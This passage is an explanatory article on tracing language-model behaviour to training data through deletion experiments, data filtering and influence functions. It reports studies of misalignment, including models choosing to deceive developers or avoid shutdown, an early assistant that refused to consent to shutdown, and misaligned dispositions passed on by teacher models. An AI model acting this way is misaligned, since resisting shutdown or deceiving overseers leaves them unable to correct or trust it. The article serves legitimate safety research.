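# Deleting training data to find where a language model's behavior comes from

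## What a deletion experiment asks

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from examples. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Training adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well. The model picks up habits as well as knowledge, and these may include flattering users, refusing harmless requests, or deceiving people in certain situations.

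A deletion experiment is a way to find out where a language model's behavior came from. Researchers remove a chosen part of the training data, obtain the model that would have resulted without it, and measure how the behavior changes. This is one form of training data attribution, which covers any method that scores training examples by how much they contributed to a model's behavior.

### How a model acquires its behavior

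Developers train a model in stages, each with its own data. OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers released the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a general corpus. Next comes mid-training, which uses 100 billion tokens that the developers chose to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet reliably act as an assistant.

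Post-training shapes how a pretrained model responds to prompts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and learns to favor responses like the chosen ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Deletion is harder to define in reinforcement learning. As *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out, a learner can change its own future data, so removing an early example also changes what the model trains on later.

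Developers know roughly what data they trained a model on, but not what effect each part of it had, because every training step slightly adjusts a great many parameters without recording what the model learned from each document. The more data there is, the harder this problem becomes. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but describes most other sources only in broad categories. Some of the data came from OpenAI's earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A model whose responses are used to train another is called a teacher model, and the model trained on them, the student, can pick up the teacher's habits along with its answers.

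The training stages also overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction examples and reasoning traces into the mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training. OpenAI reports that it made alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra throughout training, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training that aims at the values in a written constitution, but the pretraining data already included text that other models had generated. A model could learn to refuse politely or to claim it has feelings at any of these stages.

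Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, helps narrow down where a behavior comes from. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows changes from one post-training checkpoint to the next in OLMo and Apertus, two openly documented model families. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of what models report about themselves, does the same with OLMo 2. Such a comparison can show that a change happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), for example, but not which examples in the SFT data caused it. For OLMo 2, that data came to roughly 650 million tokens.

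Searching the corpus for text that resembles a behavior does not show where the behavior comes from either, because such text can be in the training data and have very little effect. OLMo 2's pretraining corpus contained assistant transcripts, an obvious possible source of assistant-like behavior. Yet in *Who Put the I in AI?* the curve for the base model stayed flat across four trillion tokens of that corpus.

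### Defining the effect of a deletion

The quantity that researchers want is a difference between two models, one trained on all the data and one trained on the same data without some subset S. If B is the rate at which a model shows the behavior, then:

effect of S = B(model trained on all the data) − B(model trained without S)

If the full model flatters users in 40% of test conversations and the model trained without the data S does so in 10%, the effect of S is 30 percentage points. A negative effect would mean that S had been holding the behavior back. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence this way. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) subtracts in the opposite order, so the same effect has the opposite sign.

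The model without S is a counterfactual. Retraining produces it by running the training again without S. Estimation uses existing models to predict the result of retraining, often with an influence function, a formula for how a model would change if an example's weight in training changed slightly. Unlearning trains the finished model further so that it acts as if it had never seen S. Estimation and unlearning only approximate the counterfactual, so their value depends on how closely they match it.

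Even an exact result depends on how the training data is changed and how the effect is measured. Li and colleagues used an image classifier simple enough that they could compute the effects of training examples accurately. They ranked the examples by the effect of removing each one, then by the effect of giving each one extra weight, and got different rankings. The rankings also changed when they measured the classifier's raw score for an answer instead of its loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The rankings differed because the methods measured different things, not because the approximations were poor. For a behavior such as deception, this is a reason to count deceptive answers directly where possible, since a more convenient numerical measure may identify different training documents.

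### Random deletions and repeated runs

A behavior may become rarer after a deletion even if the deleted data had no special connection to it. Any deletion leaves less data to learn from, and either shortens training or requires more passes over the remaining data. This can make the model slightly weaker, and a weaker model may show less of many behaviors at once, especially those that take some skill.

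Researchers compare the targeted deletion with a random-deletion control, a run that removes the same amount of data at random. If both deletions reduce the behavior equally, the choice of documents made no difference. The control has to remove data from the same stage of training, because losing 5,000 preference pairs from a small DPO set is a much bigger change than losing 5,000 web pages from a pretraining corpus.

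A tougher test compares one way of choosing documents with another. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, did this in one test using training data with planted errors, such as "Canada" in place of the correct "Italy". It removed the ten top-ranked examples for each entity, retrained the model, and counted how often the model still gave the false answer. Removing the examples chosen by attribution methods reduced the errors more than removing those chosen by baseline methods. A random control could have shown only that attribution beat chance, but this test also showed that it was worth the effort compared with the baselines.

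Training starts from random parameters and presents the data in random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. As Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress, training twice on identical data can therefore produce different models. If a model trained with the documents flatters users in 40% of conversations and one trained without them does so in 33%, the gap may come from the documents or only from the seeds. Training several models with the documents and several without them, each from a different seed, shows how much the rate varies when the data stay the same.

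*LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 small GPT-2 models to measure the tiny effects of removing single text sequences. It used a training set of 1,024 sequences and picked 50 of them for removal. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on the full set and 50 more that each lacked a different one of the chosen sequences. Models with the same seed shared their initial parameters and data order, which cancels much of the noise, so a given number of runs can detect a smaller effect.

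Attribution scores are affected by the same randomness. *f-INE* (2025) describes existing methods as extremely sensitive to the seed, the initial parameters and the order of the data. The list of "most influential" documents may differ considerably between runs, in which case the predicted effect of deleting them is unreliable.

Averaging over seeds also changes what the result describes. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that attribution for a random training process can predict how a new model would behave on average, but not how one particular model would have turned out. It proposes holding the randomness fixed so that the outputs vary only with the data. An average can also hide a change in how much runs differ. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary far more from run to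 run. In a language model, such a deletion could leave the average rate of a dangerous behavior unchanged while making the occasional run much worse.

### Necessary and sufficient data

Deletion tests whether data are necessary for a behavior, meaning that the behavior does not appear without them, given the rest of the training. To test whether the data are sufficient, researchers have to add them to a training set that does not already produce the behavior and see whether it then appears.

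Deleting data may not change a behavior even if the data can teach it. Suppose forum posts and novels could each teach a model to make threats. Deleting only one of them would change nothing, because the model would still learn to make threats from the other. The two sources together account for the whole behavior, but an experiment would show this only if it deleted both.

The opposite happens when a behavior needs several ingredients at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes an experiment on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Small models trained on synthetic sequences acquired this ability only when items in the data came in bursts and many classes of item were rare. Taking away either property removes the ability, so a deletion experiment would give each one full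 credit, and the total would be more than 100%. Deletion effects are therefore not shares of responsibility and can't be added up across a corpus.

### Concentrated and diffuse causes

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose that a model trained on n documents that support a behavior shows it at a rate of 1 − exp(−n/50). The first few dozen documents raise the rate a lot, but after a few hundred it is so close to 100% that adding more makes no visible difference.

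| Relevant documents at the start | Deleted | Left | Rate of the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 100 | about 86% |
| 1,000 | 990 (99%) | 10 | about 18% |
| 1,000 | all | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | none | 20 | about 33% |
| 20 | all | 0 | 0% |

When the behavior comes from only 20 documents, its cause is concentrated, and a researcher who finds all 20 can end the behavior by deleting them. When it comes from 1,000 documents, deleting 900 of them still leaves a rate of 86%. Those documents are the behavior's only source, but a researcher who saw this result could easily conclude that they had little to do with it. Halving the rate would require deleting about 965.

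A diffuse cause is a signal spread over so much of the data that no small deletion removes the behavior. The two kinds of cause aren't sharply separated. A thousand documents are a tiny part of a modern corpus, and a perfect search could find them all for deletion. But real searches miss some, and in the toy model the last hundred documents still produce most of the behavior after the others are deleted. With millions of relevant passages in many different wordings, even a search that finds 99% of them would leave many behind.

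Scores for single documents have the same problem. Removing one of the 20 documents lowers the rate by about 1.4 percentage points, which enough repeated runs could detect. Removing one of the 1,000 lowers it by a few billionths of a point. A method that ranks documents by their individual effects would miss the 1,000 documents, even though together they cause all of the behavior. This kind of redundancy is common enough that *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) builds a benchmark in which researchers can vary it separately from other properties of the corpus.

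The toy curve assumes that all relevant documents count equally and that nothing else in the corpus supports the behavior. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, but the basic warning does not depend on the formula. If deleting the chosen data ends a behavior and a random deletion of the same size does not, the chosen data were necessary. But the cause may lie elsewhere if the behavior survives the deletion, or the researchers may have left too much of the responsible data in the corpus.

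### The contrast with mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal components and computations that produce a model's behavior. As a model processes text, each layer passes on long lists of numbers. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and researchers look for structure in them. Barez and colleagues use "feature" to mean a structure in this activity that tracks a concept and affects how the model expresses it. To find candidate features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rebuilds the activity from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each of these directions is called an SAE feature, and it often matches a recognizable concept. A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that together carry out a computation. A probe is a simple linear detector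 that reads a concept or behavior from the activity. It can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers use interventions such as steering, in which they add a direction to the activity while the model runs and see how its behavior changes.

All of these tools help researchers find what inside the finished model carries out a behavior, whereas a deletion experiment tests what in the data produced it. Barez and colleagues describe a direction that researchers can use to steer a model toward or away from refusing requests. Researchers who know that direction still don't know which training examples gave rise to it, and a list of those examples would not explain how the model computes a refusal. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes intervening on the parts of a fixed model from asking what would change,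 on average, if developers removed data and trained again. Barez and colleagues also note that the components carrying out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm itself persists, so an internal explanation of one checkpoint may not hold for the next. A deletion effect averaged over many seeds describes the training recipe, regardless of which components each run develops.

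## Retraining from scratch without chosen documents

The most direct deletion experiment is to train a new model from scratch without the chosen documents. Each comparison requires another full pretraining run, which is so expensive that researchers usually train only one model per condition.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents on dangerous biology to see what a model would no longer know. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how a model would act if it were trained without text about AI systems. Both groups trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of the same web corpus, then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. Tice and colleagues reused the other group's unfiltered pretraining run as their baseline.

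Measuring the effect of filtering requires a baseline model trained on the unfiltered data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. But as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed with those genomes included. To allow this comparison for proteins, that study trained models of several sizes at different levels of filtering.

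### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from 24,453 scientific papers on topics close to biological weapons, such as the modification of viruses. A language model extracted technical terms from the papers, then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in these papers rather than in a set of general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms.

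The filter flagged any document containing two or more blocklisted terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 35 million out of 410 million) and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The strictest version deleted them all. Less strict versions passed flagged documents to a classifier, a small model trained on labeled examples, and deleted only those it classified as risky. In mid-training, that reduced the share deleted to 4.96%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

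To measure dangerous knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology test that serves as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The test is seriously flawed, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. The researchers dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models could answer them from the options alone. They also ran a "cloze" version, which compares the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options side by side. Guessing scores about 25% on either version.

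| Pretraining filter | Mid-training filter | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, cloze | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
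| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Filtering brought the score on the cloze version down to chance, but on the multiple-choice version the strictest filter removed only about two fifths of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Some of the remaining margin may come from test-taking skill, since a model can compare the options and rule out implausible ones.

Single training runs are noisy. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage that is unrelated to biology, these five models ranged from 47% to 54%. An eight-point drop in one filtered model would therefore be weak evidence that filtering had an effect. But all four filtered models scored at least six points below the unfiltered one on multiple choice and at least nine points below it on the cloze version, which is hard to attribute to chance.

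A low score can also mean that a model has the knowledge but does not show it. If so, a little further training on related text should bring the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the papers used to build the filter, and the models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as long as models with the best defenses added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not raise their scores. In the conference version of the paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect an attacker would have more trouble collecting good enough text.

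Resistance to fine-tuning is useful evidence, but it does not show that a model matches one trained without the deleted data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of a corpus and also trained a model against such text during pretraining. At one billion parameters, this model was harder to teach the material than one trained with filtering alone, needing over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model.

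O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. The deletion had removed facts, but the models could still learn from the rest of the corpus how to read and use a technical passage.

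### Removing text about AI systems

Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including safety research and stories about machines that turn on people. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the worry that a model will learn from such text how AI systems are likely to behave, and then behave that way itself. This is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 short scenarios with the help of a language model, basing 2,671 on articles and similar sources and 1,503 on textbook chapters. Each scenario offers an AI two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which the model being tested picks the misaligned action.

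The researchers' filter deleted any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "large language models". It also deleted documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a negative word such as "manipulates" or "dangerous". This removed 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the mid-training data, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents.

In other conditions, the researchers deleted nothing and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. These documents covered the situations in the article scenarios but not those in the textbook scenarios. The researchers also trained one model on the filtered data plus the documents about well-behaved AI. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using data from OLMo 3.

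| Training data | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | After post-training, article scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AI | 4% | 4% | 7% |

The last column gives results with a prompt that describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

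The paper's headline result, a fall from 45% to 9%, is the effect of adding documents about well-behaved AI, since both models read all the natural text about AI. The effect of deleting that natural text depends on what else the model reads. Deletion alone lowered the rate by 14 percentage points, from 45% to 31%, but it lowered the rate by only 5 points, from 9% to 4%, when the corpus also contained the added documents.

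Post-training removed a much larger share of the effect of deleting documents than of the effect of adding them. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from 14 points to about 6, or about 4 without the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt. Adding documents about well-behaved AI still lowered the rate by about 24 points, compared with 36 before post-training. Among the models trained on those documents and tested without the prompt, the filtered one did slightly worse than the unfiltered one, at 16% against 13%.

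Adding documents about badly behaved AI had a less consistent effect. It raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices by 6 points on the article scenarios and did not change it on the textbook scenarios. After post-training, the model trained with these documents chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behavior may make it easier to correct in post-training. But when they added such documents only during mid-training, the base model's rate rose to 67%, and it was still 42% after post-training. Such text can therefore push a model toward misaligned choices, but the effect depends on when in training it appears.

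The 14-point deletion effect also calls for caution. Each question has two options, so guessing would give 50%, which is close to the unfiltered model's 45%. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how often it chose by position rather than which action it favored. The reported error bars cover different wordings of the prompt, but not variation between seeds, because each condition had only one training run.

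If the filter had only made the model ignorant about AI, its answers should have moved toward 50%, but they moved away from it, which made the model look better. On a separate personality test, however, the filtered base model's answers were closer to random than the unfiltered model's, and it scored higher on traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a poor grasp of how an AI system should behave.

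### Why knowledge is easier to trace than a disposition

One WMDP-Bio question is about which mutations appeared when H5N1 flu spread through the air in a mammalian model. A language model is unlikely to infer the answer from general text. Few documents contain it, and those that do share technical vocabulary that a keyword filter can find. A model trained without those documents has to guess, and researchers know the score expected from guessing.

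A disposition is harder to isolate. A model asked whether to accept being shut down will pick an answer even if it has never read about AI. It can draw on novels, news reports and workplace advice about people who protected their own position, and no keyword list would catch all of those. There is also no score that means "no disposition", because accepting shutdown 50% of the time could come from indifference, confusion or a habit of choosing the first option.

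O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction in the conference version of *Deep Ignorance* to explain why their filter worked when earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had sometimes left safety-trained models easier to attack. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, while a propensity such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge, which would make its cause more diffuse. This is a conjecture from comparing studies that used different filters and tests, but the results in *Alignment Pretraining* fit it fairly well.

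Another difficulty is that bad examples can help a model learn what to avoid. In many of the documents about well-behaved AI, the AI considers a harmful action and rejects it. The filtered model had read little about such situations, which may be why adding good examples worked so much better than deleting bad ones.

A disposition can survive the removal of every visible example, because a teacher model can pass it on through responses that look harmless. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this in post-training by having student models train on their own responses under the guidance of a misaligned teacher. The researchers removed the 15 to 20% of responses that an AI judge rated misaligned or incoherent. The students still gave misaligned answers 34 to 40% of the time, within one percentage point of the rate without screening.

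### Filtering by token

A document may be too large a unit to delete. GPT-2's developers trained it on English web pages, yet it picked up some basic French from short quotations in them. Rathi and Radford (2026) use this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to argue that models can learn from fragments of otherwise irrelevant documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep these fragments or delete a lot of harmless text with them.

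They tested the alternative by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They first used SAE features from an existing model to label medical tokens in a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over the whole corpus. In one version, the new model could still read the medical tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. In another, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw the original.

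Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When trained with placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering harmed biology performance less than document filtering did.

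Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models learn from the few examples that a filter misses. In their tests with deliberately wrong labels, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter considerably less effective.

The unit of deletion also affected later training. Rathi and Radford taught their largest models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary requests. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused both at similar rates. Deleting pretraining text can therefore change a behavior that developers teach much later, even though none of the deleted text was about refusing.

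### What else a filter removes

A filter selects text by topic or vocabulary, so it also removes material that tends to occur alongside the suspected cause. If the retrained model behaves differently, that other material may be the reason. Rathi and Radford note that their own classifier finds text related to medical knowledge, which is not always the text that most improves medical ability.

In a labeled test set, the keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents on dangerous topics, but only 44 to 58% of the documents it flagged were on those topics. Its terms included "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such errors, and the damage they do to a dataset, among the main difficulties of filtering. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps hazardous sentences in the corpus and puts a special marker in front of them.

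Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor *Alignment Pretraining* reports a random-deletion control. This omission matters less than it seems, because deleting a random tenth of a web corpus and repeating some of the rest should barely change a model, and general test scores hardly fell in either study. A random control also would not separate the effect of the suspected documents from that of correlated material. That requires comparing the suspected documents with others that resemble them.

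O'Brien and colleagues come close to this with their gentler filters. The classifier kept many documents that contained the keywords but were not about dangerous topics, and the cloze score still fell to about 26%. In the version that used the classifier only in mid-training, they replaced the deleted mid-training documents with flagged ones that the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text roughly constant. The score fell almost as far, so the loss of ordinary biology probably doesn't explain the result. They also trained and released a model with a still narrower filter, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, but their table of filtering results does not include it. Its score would help show how small the responsible set of documents is.

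The researchers also trained filtered models on documents full of false biology, hoping to make the models even less knowledgeable, but their scores on dangerous biology often went up. Since the documents had no correct facts to teach, the researchers suspect that text that sounds like biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. If so, some of the original drop in scores may also have come from losing familiarity with that kind of text.

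The objection is stronger for *Alignment Pretraining*. Its filter was designed to catch all negative portrayals of AI, even if that meant many false positives. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among its most common triggers. It removed a news article about military ethics and a robot that seeks land mines. It also removed a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course, though a guest later imagined a war between humans and an equally intelligent species. The 14-point effect comes from removing this whole mixture, so it does not show that stories about dangerous AI were responsible.

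To test whether negative portrayals of AI cause misalignment, researchers could split the filter, training one model without those documents and another without an equal amount of neutral text about AI. If only the first deletion lowered the misalignment rate, the negative portrayals would be the likely cause. Researchers could then put just those documents back into the fully filtered corpus and check whether the rate rises again. Tice and colleagues added their documents about badly behaved AI only to the unfiltered corpus, which already contained plenty of similar material.

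## Estimating a deletion without retraining

Retraining can test a guess about which documents matter, but it is a poor way to find them, because removing each document in turn from a corpus of 410 million would take 410 million training runs. An influence function estimates the effect of each deletion from a single trained model, so researchers can rank the documents first and then choose which deletions to test by retraining.

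Influence functions come from statistics in the 1970s, and researchers brought them to neural networks in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to Anthropic language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model anyone had tried them on before was an image model with 300 million.

### From a deletion to a formula

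Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over N examples as small as possible. Suppose that one example z gets a little extra weight, ε. Training then minimizes:

average loss(θ) + ε × loss(z, θ)

If ε is −1/N, the extra term cancels the example's share of the average, which is equivalent to deleting the example. The formula comes from working out how the best parameters shift when ε moves slightly away from zero.

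A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the rate at which some quantity rises as each parameter increases. At the best parameters, the gradient of the total loss is zero, because otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. If G is the gradient of the average loss and g is the gradient of the loss on z, this condition is:

G + εg = 0

When ε rises slightly, the parameters have to move until the change in G cancels the new term. The curvature matrix H, also known as the Hessian, gives the rate at which G changes as the parameters move. The condition therefore requires:

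H × (shift in θ per unit of ε) = −g

Multiplying both sides by the inverse matrix H⁻¹ gives the shift, −H⁻¹g. The last step converts this shift into a change in behavior. Let f be a number that measures the behavior, such as the log-probability of a particular response, and let q be its gradient. Then:

influence of z on f = −q · H⁻¹g

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing the influence by N gives the estimated effect of deleting z, which is positive if z supported the behavior.

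A toy model with two parameters shows the formula at work. The model gives each text a threat score, adding a if the text mentions a robot and b if it mentions a shutdown. It trains on 30 texts. Ten mention only a robot and ten mention only a shutdown, and their correct score is 0. The other ten mention both, and their correct score is 3. The loss is half the squared error. No values of a and b fit every text, and the best compromise is a = b = 1. The curvature matrix and its inverse are:

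H = [2/3, 1/3; 1/3, 2/3]

H⁻¹ = [2, −1; −1, 2]

The behavior here is the score for a new text that mentions both, which is a + b = 2. Raising either parameter by 1 raises this score by 1, so q = (1, 1). On a training text that mentions both, the model's score is too low by 1, so g = (−1, −1). Then H⁻¹g is also (−1, −1), the influence is 2, and dividing by 30 gives an estimated effect of 0.067. Retraining without that text lowers the score by 0.071.

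| Deleted texts | Behavior measured | Estimated effect | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that mentions both | Score for a text with both | 0.067 | 0.071 |
| One that mentions only a shutdown | Score for a text with only a robot | 0.033 | 0.036 |
| All ten that mention both | Score for a text with both | 0.667 | 2 |

The second row shows why the formula includes the curvature matrix. The training text directly affects only b and the behavior depends only on a, so multiplying their gradients without the matrix gives zero. But the text still affects the behavior, because it keeps b low, and a must then be higher to fit the high scores of the texts that mention both.

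In the last row, the estimate is only a third of the true effect because the formula assumes that the tenth deletion lowers the score as much as the first. Each deletion leaves fewer texts that raise the score, so the next one lowers it more.

### Computing it for a large model

A curvature matrix for 52 billion parameters would have more than 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

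EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so each layer gets its own matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its matrix would have 16 trillion entries, which is still too many. But the gradient of each weight is the product of an input to the layer and an error signal passed back to the layer's output. EK-FAC treats these two signals as independent, which lets it build the layer's matrix from two small ones with 17 million entries between them. Since the signals are not really independent, it then corrects the matrix by keeping its directions but measuring the actual curvature along each one. Inverting the matrix now only requires dividing by these 4 million measurements, after adding a small constant so that flat directions don't produce enormous numbers.

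Researchers fit EK-FAC once per model and can reuse the result for any behavior. The older method, LiSSA, needed a new calculation for each behavior, often with thousands of steps. In Grosse and colleagues' tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster.

The other step that takes a lot of compute is calculating the gradient of every candidate text. Doing this for the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. The researchers sometimes kept only the 10,000 texts that best matched the wording of the prompt and response, but this misses texts that are related only in meaning. For most results, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered texts and stored a compressed gradient for each prompt, so that they could use each text's gradient for many prompts. This was still only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some texts that were more influential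 than those they found.

They also left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and covered only the layers that process each token separately. This omission may not matter much. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that in a very small language model, attention layers held 25% of the parameters analyzed but contributed 14.5% of the influence.

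### Why a model objected to being shut down

In one test prompt, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. An early Anthropic assistant had refused, saying it enjoyed living and learning. Grosse and colleagues looked for the pretraining texts that most increased the likelihood of this response. The assistant was fine-tuned, but they ran the calculation on models that had only been pretrained.

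For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts all shared short strings of words with the exchange but had little to do with its subject. One was about the Anglican church in colonial America, and another about a coalition government with "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These texts had few words in common with the response but shared its theme of wanting to go on living.

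Anthropic's summary of the study, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), describes a further test in which the researchers translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish. The ten most influential English texts also influenced the translated versions, considerably more so in larger models. Shared wording can't easily explain this, because the texts and the translations are in different languages.

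No single text had much effect. An influence of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of a text makes the whole response about 2.7 times as likely. For the eight prompts that the researchers plotted on the largest model, no text reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to an increase in likelihood of about 10%. Still, some texts mattered much more than others. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt. By these estimates, the objection to shutdown comes from many texts, and deleting the Hal scene alone would barely change it.

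The researchers also studied two responses in which the assistant sounded like a dangerous AI, planning to make as many paperclips as possible in one and seeking power in the other. For the largest model, the top-ranked texts were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Grosse and colleagues took this as support for the view that the model was imitating descriptions of such systems, and as weak evidence against sophisticated planning. They could not rule out planning, because a model might learn it from so many texts that none would rank high. In the later retraining experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, deleting text about AI made a base model choose misaligned actions less often. This fits the imitation account, but the filter also removed a lot of other material.

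The lists of top texts also depend on the researchers' judgment. Some high-ranking texts got nearly all their influence from a few tokens and often looked irrelevant. The researchers marked these texts as spurious and usually showed the next one instead, although they did not know whether the scores were errors or real effects.

### Where the formula departs from retraining

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. Large models have many sets of parameters that fit the data about equally well, and developers stop training before reaching any exact minimum. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions therefore match retraining poorly in neural networks.

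The formula approximates a small adjustment to the finished model, rather than training a new model without the text. The adjustment changes the loss on one text, with a penalty for altering the model's other predictions or moving its parameters far. If the text helped a circuit form early in training, a model trained without it might have developed differently, but adjusting the finished model would not show this. The researchers checked EK-FAC against such adjustments and never against retraining, so their checks show that EK-FAC computes the formula well, but not whether the formula predicts the effect of a deletion.

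It can be hard to tell whether an influence estimate reflects the model or the method. Grosse and colleagues made up a sentence naming Zorald Pfaff as the first president of the Republic of Astrobia and estimated which training sentences would help a model complete it. Sentences that gave the office before the name had a strong influence. Sentences that gave the name first had much less, and removing the office from them made no difference. The model may fail to learn the relation from the reversed sentences, but the researchers note that full training could also include a kind of learning that the formula misses.

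The formula also ignores the order of training. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a model is trained in two stages, the formula treats the final parameters as the best fit to both datasets, even if the second stage made the model forget some of what it learned in the first. This is a serious limitation for assistants, which are trained in several stages. Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because the training data depend on the model's own earlier answers.

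### Following the training run

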